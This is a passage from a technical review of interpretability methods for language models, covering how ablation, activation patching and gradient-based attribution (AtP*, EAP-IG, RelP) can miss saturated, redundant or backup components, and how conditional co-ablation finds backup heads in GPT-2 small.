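| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.00 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.00 |

The pattern is very clean, but it partly follows from the sorting rule. An edge is labeled OR because noising it alone has little effect, so we would expect removing it alone to have little effect too.

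The completeness test is more informative. Chen and colleagues removed circuits of equal size from the model and measured its remaining accuracy on IOI. A lower figure is better, since it means that the circuit contained more of what the model needs. With 500 edges, the results were:

| Search method | Noising | Denoising | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
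| Learned masks | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Edge attribution patching improved the most, as expected, because it finds no OR edges when it uses only noising. Denoising alone accounts for nearly all of the improvement, but noising is still worth keeping because the combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, while the denoising circuits were less faithful. The preprint acknowledges that the benefit is therefore largely theoretical.

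The combined search was also more stable. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair disagreed. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, combining the directions reduced the average disagreement by about 22 edges for ACDC and 90 for learned masks. We would expect this reduction if the noising searches had been picking OR edges arbitrarily.

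In the IOI circuit, where the heads' roles were already known, the edges into an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while the edges into an AND gate usually came from heads with different roles. This gives the gate labels some independent support. The proportions of the gate types are less meaningful, because they depend on the search method as well as on the model. ACDC found similar numbers of all three types, while learned masks found mostly ADDER edges. *Navigating by Old Maps*, a 2026 paper on how training after the initial stage changes circuits, uses the same gates and the same combined search.

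### The combined search on the five-input unit

Chen and colleagues write that any circuit can be decomposed into AND, OR and ADDER gates. In a purely logical sense, this is true of the five-input unit. There are ten ways to choose three inputs from five, and the unit is on when at least one of these triples is entirely on. It is therefore an OR of ten ANDs:

(1 AND 2 AND 3) OR (1 AND 2 AND 4) OR … OR (3 AND 4 AND 5)

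Each input belongs to six of the ten triples. Noising one input disables those six but leaves the other four on, and any one of them is enough to keep the unit on. Denoising one input doesn't complete any triple. Both directions fail because the triples share inputs. The proof that the two directions recover all the edges assumes that no gate sits between the receiver and the output, but here every AND feeds an OR. The ten ANDs are also only a way to describe the unit, and the network has no separate component for each triple that a researcher could patch.

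What the combined search reports depends on the algorithm:

- **Edge attribution patching** gives all five inputs scores near zero in both directions, so it finds none of them.
- **ACDC with the same order in both directions** drops inputs 1 and 2 and keeps 3, 4 and 5 each time. Since both directions find these three, the method labels them as ADDER edges, although their effects are nothing like additive.
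- **ACDC with opposite orders** keeps 3, 4 and 5 when noising and 1, 2 and 3 when denoising. Together the two runs recover all five inputs, but the method labels 1 and 2 as OR, 4 and 5 as AND, and 3 as ADDER.

Searching in different orders therefore helps find the inputs, but the labels are wrong, since all five inputs do exactly the same thing. In the conference version of the paper, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other gates may exist, such as XOR, which is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. They argue that the three types still cover every edge in the circuits that noising and denoising produce. This follows from the definitions, because an edge found by either method or both always gets one of the three labels. The argument doesn't cover edges that neither method finds.

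### When every patch flips a decision and no ablation does

In the five-input unit, patching and ablation fail together. They can also give opposite answers about the same component. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* considers a decision that depends on the sign of a score, where the score is a constant plus one contribution c from each component. The score is positive on a donor input and negative on a receiver input. The experimenter intervenes on the receiver run:

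- change in score from patching = c(donor) − c(receiver)
- change in score from ablating = −c(receiver)

Patching depends on the contrast between the two inputs, while ablation depends only on the component's level on one of them. Neither change limits the size of the other. If the receiver's score lies a distance g below zero, every single patch flips the decision and no single ablation does whenever each component satisfies

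−c(receiver) < g < c(donor) − c(receiver)

The proof constructs such a case for any number of components from two upwards. With three, let each contribute 1 on the donor and −0.5 on the receiver, and let the constant be 0.5:

| Intervention on the receiver run | Score |
|---|---|
| None | −1 |
| Patch any one component | +0.5 |
| Ablate any one component | −0.5 |
| Ablate all three | +0.5 |

The contributions here add up, with no component compensating for another, and the only threshold is the sign of the score. Each ablation moves the score halfway to zero, so the null result also depends on counting flipped decisions rather than measuring the change in score.

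The theorem assumes that removing one contribution leaves the others unchanged. This is only approximately true in a transformer, since removing a head changes the input to later layers. The paper tested the prediction in a small transformer trained to look up values by key. A marker indicated whether the displayed key was the true one or a scrambled version that the network had to decode. In one trained network, patching the output of the first MLP layer flipped the answer in 85% of cases. The median recovery was 1.043, meaning that the score moved slightly past its donor value. Ablating the weights that produce this output still left 57% of answers correct on the scrambled format. The two interventions therefore gave different estimates of how much the component matters. But the ablation did cause errors on the other 43%, and the test involved one component, not several that each suffice.

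Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, looked for the same disagreement in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model not trained for the purpose. For each of five IOI examples, a search selected six heads or MLP layers whose patching restored the answer. The effect of patching all six differed from the effect of setting all six to zero by 0.224 to 0.852, on a scale where 1 is full recovery. This shows that the choice between patching and ablation can matter a great deal in a pretrained model, but it doesn't test the claim about single components because the comparison involves whole sets. Khemais calls the overall results mixed.

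### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers knew about this kind of failure long before researchers began patching neural networks. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces it to the counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis formalised in 1973. In the theory's simplest form, an event depends on a cause if the event happens when the cause is present and would not have happened without it. Ablation tests the second condition by removing the cause and checking whether the event still happens.

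Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, both rocks hit it at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. If either person had not thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so by the counterfactual test neither throw was a cause. This is called overdetermination. In Mueller's neural version, two neurons can each push a third close to the upper plateau of a logistic function. When both are active, removing either one barely changes the third.

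In preemption, unlike overdetermination, one cause prevents another from having an effect. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, Billy's throw has no effect, although it would have broken the bottle without hers. Mueller classifies backup heads as a case of preemption because they contribute little until another head is removed. A researcher can find a backup by removing the components already known and testing again. With overdetermination, the researcher may not be able to find a first component to remove.

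Suzy or Billy could break the bottle alone, but no single input can turn on the five-input unit. Instead, any of ten overlapping groups of three inputs is enough. The unit also illustrates Mueller's point that dependence doesn't always carry along a chain. Changing one input changes the sum, and the sum determines the output, yet the output stays the same.

Mueller recommends both ablating a component when it is active and injecting a high activation when it is inactive, which covers AND and OR gates. The strength of the injection matters, because injecting a single input at its normal value of 1 doesn't turn on the five-input unit, but injecting it at 3 would.

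Mueller argues that these omissions matter even in a large search because they are not random. If networks encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single ablations will systematically miss the more redundant kinds. Because neural networks are continuous, a redundant cause should still have some small effect, but researchers discard effects below a cut-off, which turns the continuous measurement back into a yes-or-no judgement. In the five-input unit, the remaining effect is far below any practical cut-off.

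It is less clear how often this happens in language models. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of causes in neural networks usually add together, so each cause can be detected. Evidence from 2026 is mixed.

*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) tracked the ability to copy text as several language models were trained. Shortly after the ability appeared, ablating single heads identified the parts of a circuit. By the end of training, ablating any one head in the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters left accuracy unchanged at 0.95. The paper concludes that the ability had spread into interchangeable copies. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether those copies work at the same time (overdetermination) or take over when one fails (preemption).

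*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found three edges that many independently discovered IOI circuits shared. Removing all three from those circuits reduced average accuracy to 52.3%, but in a circuit made of only these three edges, removing any one made essentially no difference. An OR gate would behave like this, and so would a unit that needs two of three inputs. Removing pairs distinguishes them, because only the OR gate still works with one input. The importance of the three edges also depends on how broadly the task is defined. When the paper split the prompts by the order of the names, it found small working circuits without any of the three edges.

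Single ablations can easily detect another form of redundancy. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) ablated learned features of Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity, alone and in groups from the same biological pathway. The joint effect was 0.74 of the sum of the separate effects for pairs and 0.59 for triples. In the five-input unit, by contrast, removing three inputs has a joint effect around a million times the sum of the separate ones. The study found no group whose joint effect exceeded the sum, and so no sign of such units among the groups it tested.

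### A gate that no prompt activates

In all the examples so far, some set of ablations reveals the mechanism. This isn't true of a gate that stays inactive on every prompt in the test set. Suppose a component g can block the five-input unit:

output = (1 − g) / (1+exp(−10(m−2.5)))

If g is 0 on all the clean and corrupted prompts, then patching it, ablating it to zero, and ablating it to its mean over those prompts all leave it at 0. Ablating other components at the same time doesn't reveal g's effect either, because g remains 0. But on a prompt where g is 1, g would switch the output off completely.

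Gates that are active on few inputs may be common. The essay *how to think about activation patching* describes a model as a mass of circuits, many of them too specialised to matter on the vast majority of inputs. If a gate is active on one prompt in a thousand, a random sample of 100 prompts will miss it about 90% of the time. A sample needs about 3,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including one that activates the gate. A circuit search is even less likely to include such a prompt if all its prompts come from a few templates. For example, if every factual question names a famous person, the search may never activate the features that respond to an unfamiliar name.

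Methods that study weights instead of activations have the same problem if they rely on a narrow set of prompts. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) splits a network's weights into simple parts and uses as few of them as possible to reproduce its behaviour on chosen data. Everything inactive on that data goes into a remainder, where it is "essentially lost". Redundant parts can be lost too, because when several feed one saturated softmax, the method is trained to switch off as many as possible. In a toy model built with redundant mechanisms, it missed many of the attention parts.

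Taking replacement values from a wider range of text can help, but it matters whether the researcher inserts their mean or individual samples. If g is active on 2% of the wider text, its mean is 0.02, and inserting this lowers the output only from 1 to 0.98. Resampling inserts the full value of 1 in about one draw in fifty and switches the output off each time. A researcher will see this in the individual results but may overlook it in the average. Setting g to 1 directly reveals its effect in a single run. This shows what g can do when active, but the researcher still has to find a real prompt that activates it.

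## Choosing a measure and a gradient method that do not saturate

Ablation misses the inputs to the five-input unit because the unit itself is saturated. The output measure and the gradient can saturate too. A measure such as accuracy may already be at its limit, and the gradients that many circuit searches use instead of real patches can be near zero even where a patch would have a large effect. Better measures and gradient methods avoid these errors, but they can't make a saturated unit respond.

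### Floors and ceilings in the output measure

Suppose a model has only two candidate answers, and four components each add 2 to the logit difference in favour of the right one. The probability of the right answer is then 1/(1+exp(−d)), where d is the logit difference. Removing the components one after another gives:

| Components left | Logit difference | Probability of the right answer | Model's choice |
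|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0.9997 | right |
| 3 | 6 | 0.9975 | right |
| 2 | 4 | 0.982 | right |
| 1 | 2 | 0.881 | right |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | tie |

Each removal lowers the logit difference by 2. The first lowers the probability by only 0.002, while the last lowers it by 0.38. Accuracy stays at 100% until no component is left. Someone who measured only probability or accuracy could mistake these components for a threshold mechanism, or dismiss any one of them as irrelevant, although their effects on the logit difference add up. Probability and accuracy also saturate near zero. If a component raises the logit difference from −8 to −6, the probability rises only from 0.0003 to 0.0025, and accuracy stays at zero.

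Using the logarithm of the probability partly solves the saturation problem. When the probability is near 0, its logarithm changes as much as the logit difference does, from −8.0 to −6.0. But the logarithm can't exceed 0, so it flattens when the probability is near 1, where the first removal in the table changes it only from −0.0003 to −0.0025. The logit difference has no floor or ceiling, but it depends on which competing answer the researcher chooses.

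Switching to the logit difference also helps to distinguish saturation in the measure from saturation in the network, because it removes only the first. Suppose the five-input unit were the model's last step, and its output were the probability of the right answer. The logit would be 10(m−2.5), which falls from 25 to 15 when one input is turned off, so the effect is easy to see. But if the unit is in a middle layer, later layers receive only its saturated output. If they multiply that output by 8 and add it to the logit difference, turning off one input changes the logit difference by only about 0.000002.

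### An audit of attention-head ablation

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, used GPT-2 small to audit the common experiment of setting one attention head's output to zero and recording how much worse the model does. In the main task, copying, the model read four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to continue with the fourth. The comparison task was adding two numbers from 1 to 20. Each task had 200 examples.

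Where the code inserts the zeros determines what the ablation removes. An attention layer computes each head's result separately, then multiplies all the results by one matrix, the output projection, which mixes the heads. For example, if two heads produce 3 and 1, and the projection returns their sum and difference, the output is 4 and 2. Zeroing the first head's result before the projection changes the output to 1 and −1. Zeroing the first number after the projection leaves 0 and 2, which removes only part of each head's contribution.

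Huang found this mistake in existing code and compared the effects it produced with those from the correct version. Across the 144 heads, the two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and they shared none of their five most important heads. A null result for a head may therefore mean only that the code never removed that head.

GPT-2 small got 0% of the sums and 99.5% of the copying examples right, so accuracy had little room to fall on arithmetic and was nearly perfect on copying. Huang therefore used log-probability, which averaged −7.44 on the sums and −0.83 on copying. A log-probability of −0.83 corresponds to a probability of about 0.44. The model was nearly always right on copying without being confident, so log-probability could still show changes on that task. If the model had given the right word a probability of 0.9997, log-probability would have been almost as saturated as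 accuracy.

Huang selected the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying examples, then measured them again on the other half. The controls were 1,000 random sets of five heads, and 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the selected five. The table shows the average fall in log-probability from removing one head at a time, in GPT-2 small and in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative with six layers:

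| Heads and task | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads, copying | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads, copying | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Heads from the same layers, copying | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Selected heads, copying minus arithmetic | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Random heads, copying minus arithmetic | 0.011 | 0.023 |

A fall of 0.412 cuts the probability of the right word by about a third, and none of the control sets matched it. But removing the selected heads also hurt arithmetic. In GPT-2 small, about 8% of the random sets showed at least as large a difference between the tasks, and this share rose to 27% in a repeat with 500 examples per task. The five heads matter for copying, but the evidence doesn't show that their effect is specific to it. In DistilGPT2, the difference between the tasks was clear.

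These controls guard against mistaking an arbitrary head for an important one, but not against missing an important one. Huang removed heads only one at a time, so a head that feeds a saturated unit would probably not have been among the five selected.

### Attribution patching

Even with a good measure, patching every component can be too expensive. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations, and each would need its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, study a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once:

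estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × (gradient of the measure at the clean activation)

Edge attribution patching (EAP) makes the same estimate for connections. It extrapolates linearly from the clean activation to the corrupted one, using the gradient at the clean activation, so it is accurate only if the real response is nearly linear between them. Li and Subramani note that a gradient near zero makes the score small no matter how much the activation matters.

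On the clean run of the five-input unit, the gradient for each input is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is about 2,200 times smaller than the 3 × 10⁻⁷ effect of patching the input. Both are too small to notice, so using the gradient instead of patching makes no practical difference here. The choice matters when patching would reveal the input's effect. If the clean prompt turns on only three of the inputs, patching one of them lowers the output by 0.987, but the gradient-based estimate is only 0.066.

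### How AtP\* corrects the estimate

Attention is prone to this error because its softmax saturates when one position's score is far ahead. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, and patching a key changes one position's lead from 6 to −2. The weight on that position falls by 0.88, from 0.998 to 0.119, but the gradient at a lead of 6 gives an estimated fall of only 0.02. In the model Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found many keys and queries that attribution patching ranked far too low, often where patching strongly changed the attention weights.

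Their corrected method, AtP\*, computes the softmax exactly and approximates only what comes after it. For a query, it works as follows:

1. Run both prompts. Store the keys and attention weights of the clean run and the queries of the corrupted run.
2. Combine the corrupted query with the clean keys, and put the resulting scores through the softmax.
3. Subtract the clean attention weights from the new ones.
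4. Multiply each difference by the gradient of the measure with respect to that attention weight, and add up the products.

For a key, AtP\* combines one corrupted key with the clean queries. In the example above, step 3 gives the true fall of 0.88. Correcting every query and key takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

AtP\* also handles cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the measure by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.8 through a later layer, for a true total of 0.2. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as −1.0 instead of −0.8, the estimated total is 0. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1.0, so the component's average is no longer 0.

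Kramár and colleagues report the benefit mainly in terms of rankings and the amount of computation required. On a pair of prompts asking which countries Barcelona and Beijing are in, the softmax correction accounted for most of the reduction in false negatives among attention components. Blocking layers greatly improved the ranks of the most underrated neurons. Blocking helped less when they averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompts.

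A false negative in these tests is a component with a large effect when patched alone but a small estimated effect. The corrections therefore can't reveal components that single patches miss. Kramár and colleagues propose a similar correction for MLP neurons, which approximates the change in a neuron's total input and then computes the neuron's output exactly. For the five-input unit, this would give the correct value of 0.987 with three inputs on. With all five on, it would give 0.0000003, which is also correct but doesn't help find the input.

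### Integrated gradients

A gradient method can avoid this limit if it moves all the inputs together. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, do this with EAP-IG, which combines EAP with integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which parts of an input matter to a prediction. It averages the gradient over several points on a straight line between the corrupted input and the clean one:

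score = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × (average gradient along the line)

*Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) explains the idea with a function that rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, which suggests that x doesn't matter. But on the way from 0 to 2 the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output.

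On the five-input unit, all the inputs go from 0 to 1 together along the line, so their sum crosses the threshold at 2.5. Ignoring the sign, each input's exact score is 0.2, and the five scores add up to 1, the whole change in the output. Single patches and attribution patching both give scores near zero.

In practice, a program can evaluate the gradient at only a limited number of points, and the unit's slope is steep only in a narrow stretch around 2.5. With few steps, the score depends heavily on whether a point happens to land there:

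| Number of steps | Score per input, gradient taken at the middle of each step | Score per input, gradient taken at the end of each step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.141 | 0.263 |
| 20 | 0.198 | 0.202 |
| Exact | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Hanna and colleagues use five steps and take the gradient at the end of each, which would give every input about an eighth of its proper score. One can check whether the path has enough steps by adding up the inputs' scores and comparing the total with the real difference between the two runs. Here the total would be 0.13 instead of 1, so the path needs more steps.

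A researcher can also run the network forward at a few points to find where the output changes, then concentrate the gradient steps there. In the example, nearly 99% of the change happens as the sum goes from 2 to 3. Walker and colleagues tried this on image classifiers. With their variant of integrated gradients, which gives more weight to gradients where the output changes fast, 50 steps placed this way did as well as 600 evenly spaced ones. The placement made little difference to ordinary integrated gradients on those models.

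Flat stretches also occur in language models. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined a connection on the IOI task using five steps and found gradients near zero in the first and last fifths of the line. Replacing the straight line with a path that adapts to the model's gradients improved faithfulness by up to 17.7%.

The result also depends on which components change along the integration path. EAP-IG blends the two prompts at the input, so every component changes at once. Arora and colleagues give the formula for a version that changes one component and holds the others at their clean values. With enough steps, this gives exactly the effect of patching that component alone, so each input of the saturated unit again gets a score of 0.0000003. A study that reports using "integrated gradients" therefore needs to specify the version.

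Hanna and colleagues compared EAP-IG with EAP on six tasks in GPT-2 small and found that EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. On a task of naming the category a word belongs to, such as gems for diamonds, EAP's circuits were only halfway to full faithfulness at 2,000 edges. But on IOI, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits found with real patches quickly passed 0.8.

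Unlike EAP, EAP-IG also works with KL divergence as the measure. EAP takes its gradient at the clean run, where the divergence from the clean output is 0, its minimum, so the gradient is zero for every component.

### What recent circuit studies use

EAP-IG is now a common choice. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) uses it to look for the source of exaggerated confidence in language models, and *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses it to find circuits for editing a model's knowledge. Both papers use EAP-IG to avoid gradient saturation.

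*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) needs no path because it treats each nonlinear step as linear. For a neuron's activation function, it uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope. A saturated unit can have a slope near zero and a ratio well above zero. The published method doesn't cover a plain logistic unit, but the same idea would give each of the five inputs a score of 10 × 1/25 = 0.4. These scores add up to 2, and the unit's constant term contributes −1, so the total equals the unit's output of 1. All five inputs would be easy to find, although their scores would be twice those from exact integrated gradients.

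Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with real patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's advantage was smaller for attention outputs. On subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues found that RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost all settings, using one backward pass instead of ten.

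RelP holds attention weights fixed, so it gives a component no credit for changing where a later head attends, as the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit do. The ratio is also close to zero for a neuron that is off on the clean prompt, so RelP can miss the components that feed an inactive gate.

In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) score components without using corrupted prompts. They compute gradients with respect to the model's weights on several paraphrases of each prompt, then score each component by how strongly it contributes to the patterns these gradients share. On twelve tasks in two small models, this method performed about as well as the EAP methods or better. But the gradients are computed on complete prompts rather than at points between two prompts, so if a unit is saturated on every paraphrase, the gradients for the weights that feed it will be near zero.

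### When gradients and ablation disagree

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) compared gradient and ablation rankings of components in small transformers trained to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each model had 16 attention heads and four MLP layers. Ye tested the models on longer lists than those used in training and aimed for lengths where accuracy was between 20% and 75%, because effects were too small to measure reliably above that range. The gradient score was the average size of the gradient with respect to a component's weights. Attribution patching differs from this score in that it also accounts for how much the activation changes between two prompts.

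On the reversal task, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.72, where 1 means identical order and −1 means opposite order. But removing the two components whose importance gradients most underestimated reduced accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, while removing the two they most overestimated reduced it by 10.1. On the sorting task, the correlation averaged only 0.27 across ten training runs and was −0.18 in one of them. Heads in the second layer tended to have large gradients and small ablation effects, while the reverse was true in the last layer.

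The sorting heads with large gradients and small ablation effects mattered much more when Ye removed them together. Removing one lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8. The models had about 3.5 such heads each, so their separate losses would add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss is about four times that sum. Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure compares it with the average loss from a single head. The joint loss also varied widely, from 10 points in one run to 73 in another. In two runs accuracy fell to zero, so the drop in accuracy may understate the damage in those runs.

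Ye concludes that gradients overvalue these heads. The joint ablation suggests instead that the gradients correctly ranked the group as important and that the single ablations were misleading. The ranking may still partly reflect position in the network, since gradients were about three times larger in the second layer than in the last. A component with a large gradient but a small ablation effect needs to be tested together with others before it is left out of a circuit.

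## Finding backup components by removing others first

Removing a component can change what later components do. In the indirect-object task, three name-mover heads supply most of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name. When Wang and colleagues removed all three, the logit difference that measures this preference fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. Researchers call it self-repair when a behaviour partly survives in this way. A backup component is one that matters little until another component is removed. Ablating one component at a time can miss a name mover, because backups replace it, and can also miss a backup, because the name movers are still there.

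### Three ways a behaviour survives

A component's direct effect is the amount it adds to the right token's logit without going through any later component. If nothing later responds to an ablation, the logit should fall by exactly this amount. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the discrepancy:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

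If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Wang and colleagues selected the eight backup name movers in their circuit using a 2% cut-off on effect size, which they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight resembled name movers even before the removal, while the others attended equally to both names or mainly to the repeated one. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, had produced the backups.

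McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. Often a later attention layer then contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

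The MLP layers respond to an ablation by suppressing less, not by taking over the removed component's role. Suppose one component adds 1.0 to a logit and a later one reacts by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first also removes the reaction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) traced this process in GPT-2 small's two negative name movers, which lower the score of a word that earlier components already predict, if it has appeared in the text. When the name movers are removed, these heads have less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the self-repair by later attention heads. The backup heads work by a different mechanism.

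If a head's output points in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, removing it makes the stream smaller, so the final normalisation step scales up everything that remains. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, the head directly contributes 0.5 of that, and removing the head scales up the rest by 2%. The logit becomes 1.02 × (10 − 0.5) = 9.69. It drops by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so normalisation alone has restored 0.19.

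Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text in several models. Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the head's original direct effect. Normalisation restored around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough, partly because they had to cap extreme values. Elsewhere in the paper they give 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. They also observed backup name movers copying names in ordinary text, so "backup" describes a head's role in one task, not a permanent function.

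Some apparent repair may come from components that oppose each other in every run. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's contributions in five of seven model families, though not in GPT-2. The correction grows roughly in proportion to the preceding layer's contribution, so it should shrink when that contribution does. Ahmad and colleagues likewise found that, on the indirect-object task, the opposing heads are coupled before any deletion.

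### Conditional co-ablation

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use self-repair to find backups. They remove the known components on purpose and look for others that become more important:

1. Choose a primary set S of components known or suspected to produce the behaviour.
2. In the intact model, ablate each remaining component u alone and record how far the output moves.
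3. Ablate all of S together and record the new output.
4. With S still removed, ablate each u again and record how far the output moves from the one in step 3.
5. Rank the components by how much their effect has grown.

The score is

growth(u) = E(effect of u with S removed) − E(effect of u with S present)

where E measures the size of a change in the logits. If vᵢ is the change in token i's logit and pᵢ is the probability the intact model gives that token, then

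E = Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², averaged over prompts

Here v̄ is the average change, weighted by the same probabilities. Subtracting it removes any shift common to all the logits, since such a shift doesn't affect the model's predictions. The researcher doesn't need to specify a right answer.

A component that matters equally in both conditions gets a score of zero, even if its effect is large. With three heads in the primary set, GPT-2 small has 141 candidates, which require 284 runs per prompt. The procedure took about six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using 48 prompts on one GPU.

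Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component until the primary set is gone. Their proof constructs a model with

output = q + (1 − q) × b

where q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is absent, and b is the backup's activation. A further component, n, is active but has no connection to the output.

| Component | Activation | Gradient, intact model | Ablation effect, intact model | Ablation effect, primary set removed |
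|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Irrelevant n | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

While q is 1, the formula multiplies b by zero, so changing b does nothing. Any score based only on a component's own activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model must therefore rank b and n equally. The proof doesn't cover scores that compare components with each other or use the model's weights.

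### The test on the indirect-object circuit

Gong and colleagues used the three name movers as the primary set and checked whether the method found the eight documented backups. On their prompts the intact model's logit difference was 2.57, and removing groups of heads lowered it as follows:

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
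| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone does little damage, but removing both does 1.9 times as much as expected from their separate effects. Even then, about half of the logit difference remains, so the eight backups aren't the only other source of the behaviour. The direct contributions also suggest this. Removing the name movers raised the total contribution of the eight backups from 0.57 to 1.68, and raised that of the other 133 heads by slightly more, from −0.77 to 0.39. Those 133 include the negative name movers, so part of their rise is weaker suppression.

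The main measure of success was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Ranking method | Name movers present or removed | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, adapted to heads | Present | 0.581 |
| Single ablation | Present | 0.603 |
| AtP\*, with layer blocking | Present | 0.665 |
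| Single ablation | Removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in AtP\* score | Both | 0.938 |
| Growth in ablation effect (conditional co-ablation) | Both | 0.941 |

The comparison between the two conditions matters most, since AtP\* does almost as well as real ablation once it makes the same comparison. Despite an AUC of 0.941, the method's top eight heads included only four of the documented backups, and its top 20 included about six.

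Other measurements on the intact model can also do well if the researcher already knows which heads are the name movers. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers gives an AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by their attention to the right name gives 0.96. The 0.665 is therefore the best result only among the standard attribution scores.

The test is also somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore compiled a second list of backups from attention patterns, weights and direct contributions in the intact model. Conditional co-ablation recovered the five heads on this list with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

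Gong and colleagues tested whether removing any three important heads would expose the same backups. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage to the task, overall change in the output, and depth in the network. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, the AUC was only about 0.40. Holding normalisation's scaling factors at their intact values raised the name movers' AUC to 0.983, so normalisation doesn't explain the result either.

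Gong and colleagues then used a freezing test to check whether the selected heads' response preserves the behaviour. After removing the name movers, they held eight heads at their outputs from the intact run, so the heads still contributed but couldn't respond to the removal. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57 when the frozen heads were the documented backups and by 0.90 when they were the method's top eight. Freezing random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation.

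A set of heads with a larger loss isn't necessarily a better match for the backups. Eight heads chosen because their output tracks the name movers' gave a loss of 1.97. Gong and colleagues therefore also removed each method's eight heads along with the name movers, and compared the resulting logit difference with the one from removing the documented backups. The two differed on average by 0.99 for conditional co-ablation, 1.79 for the heads that track the name movers and 1.24 for random heads. They call 0.99 a close match, but it is more than a third of the original logit difference and only modestly better than the result for random heads.

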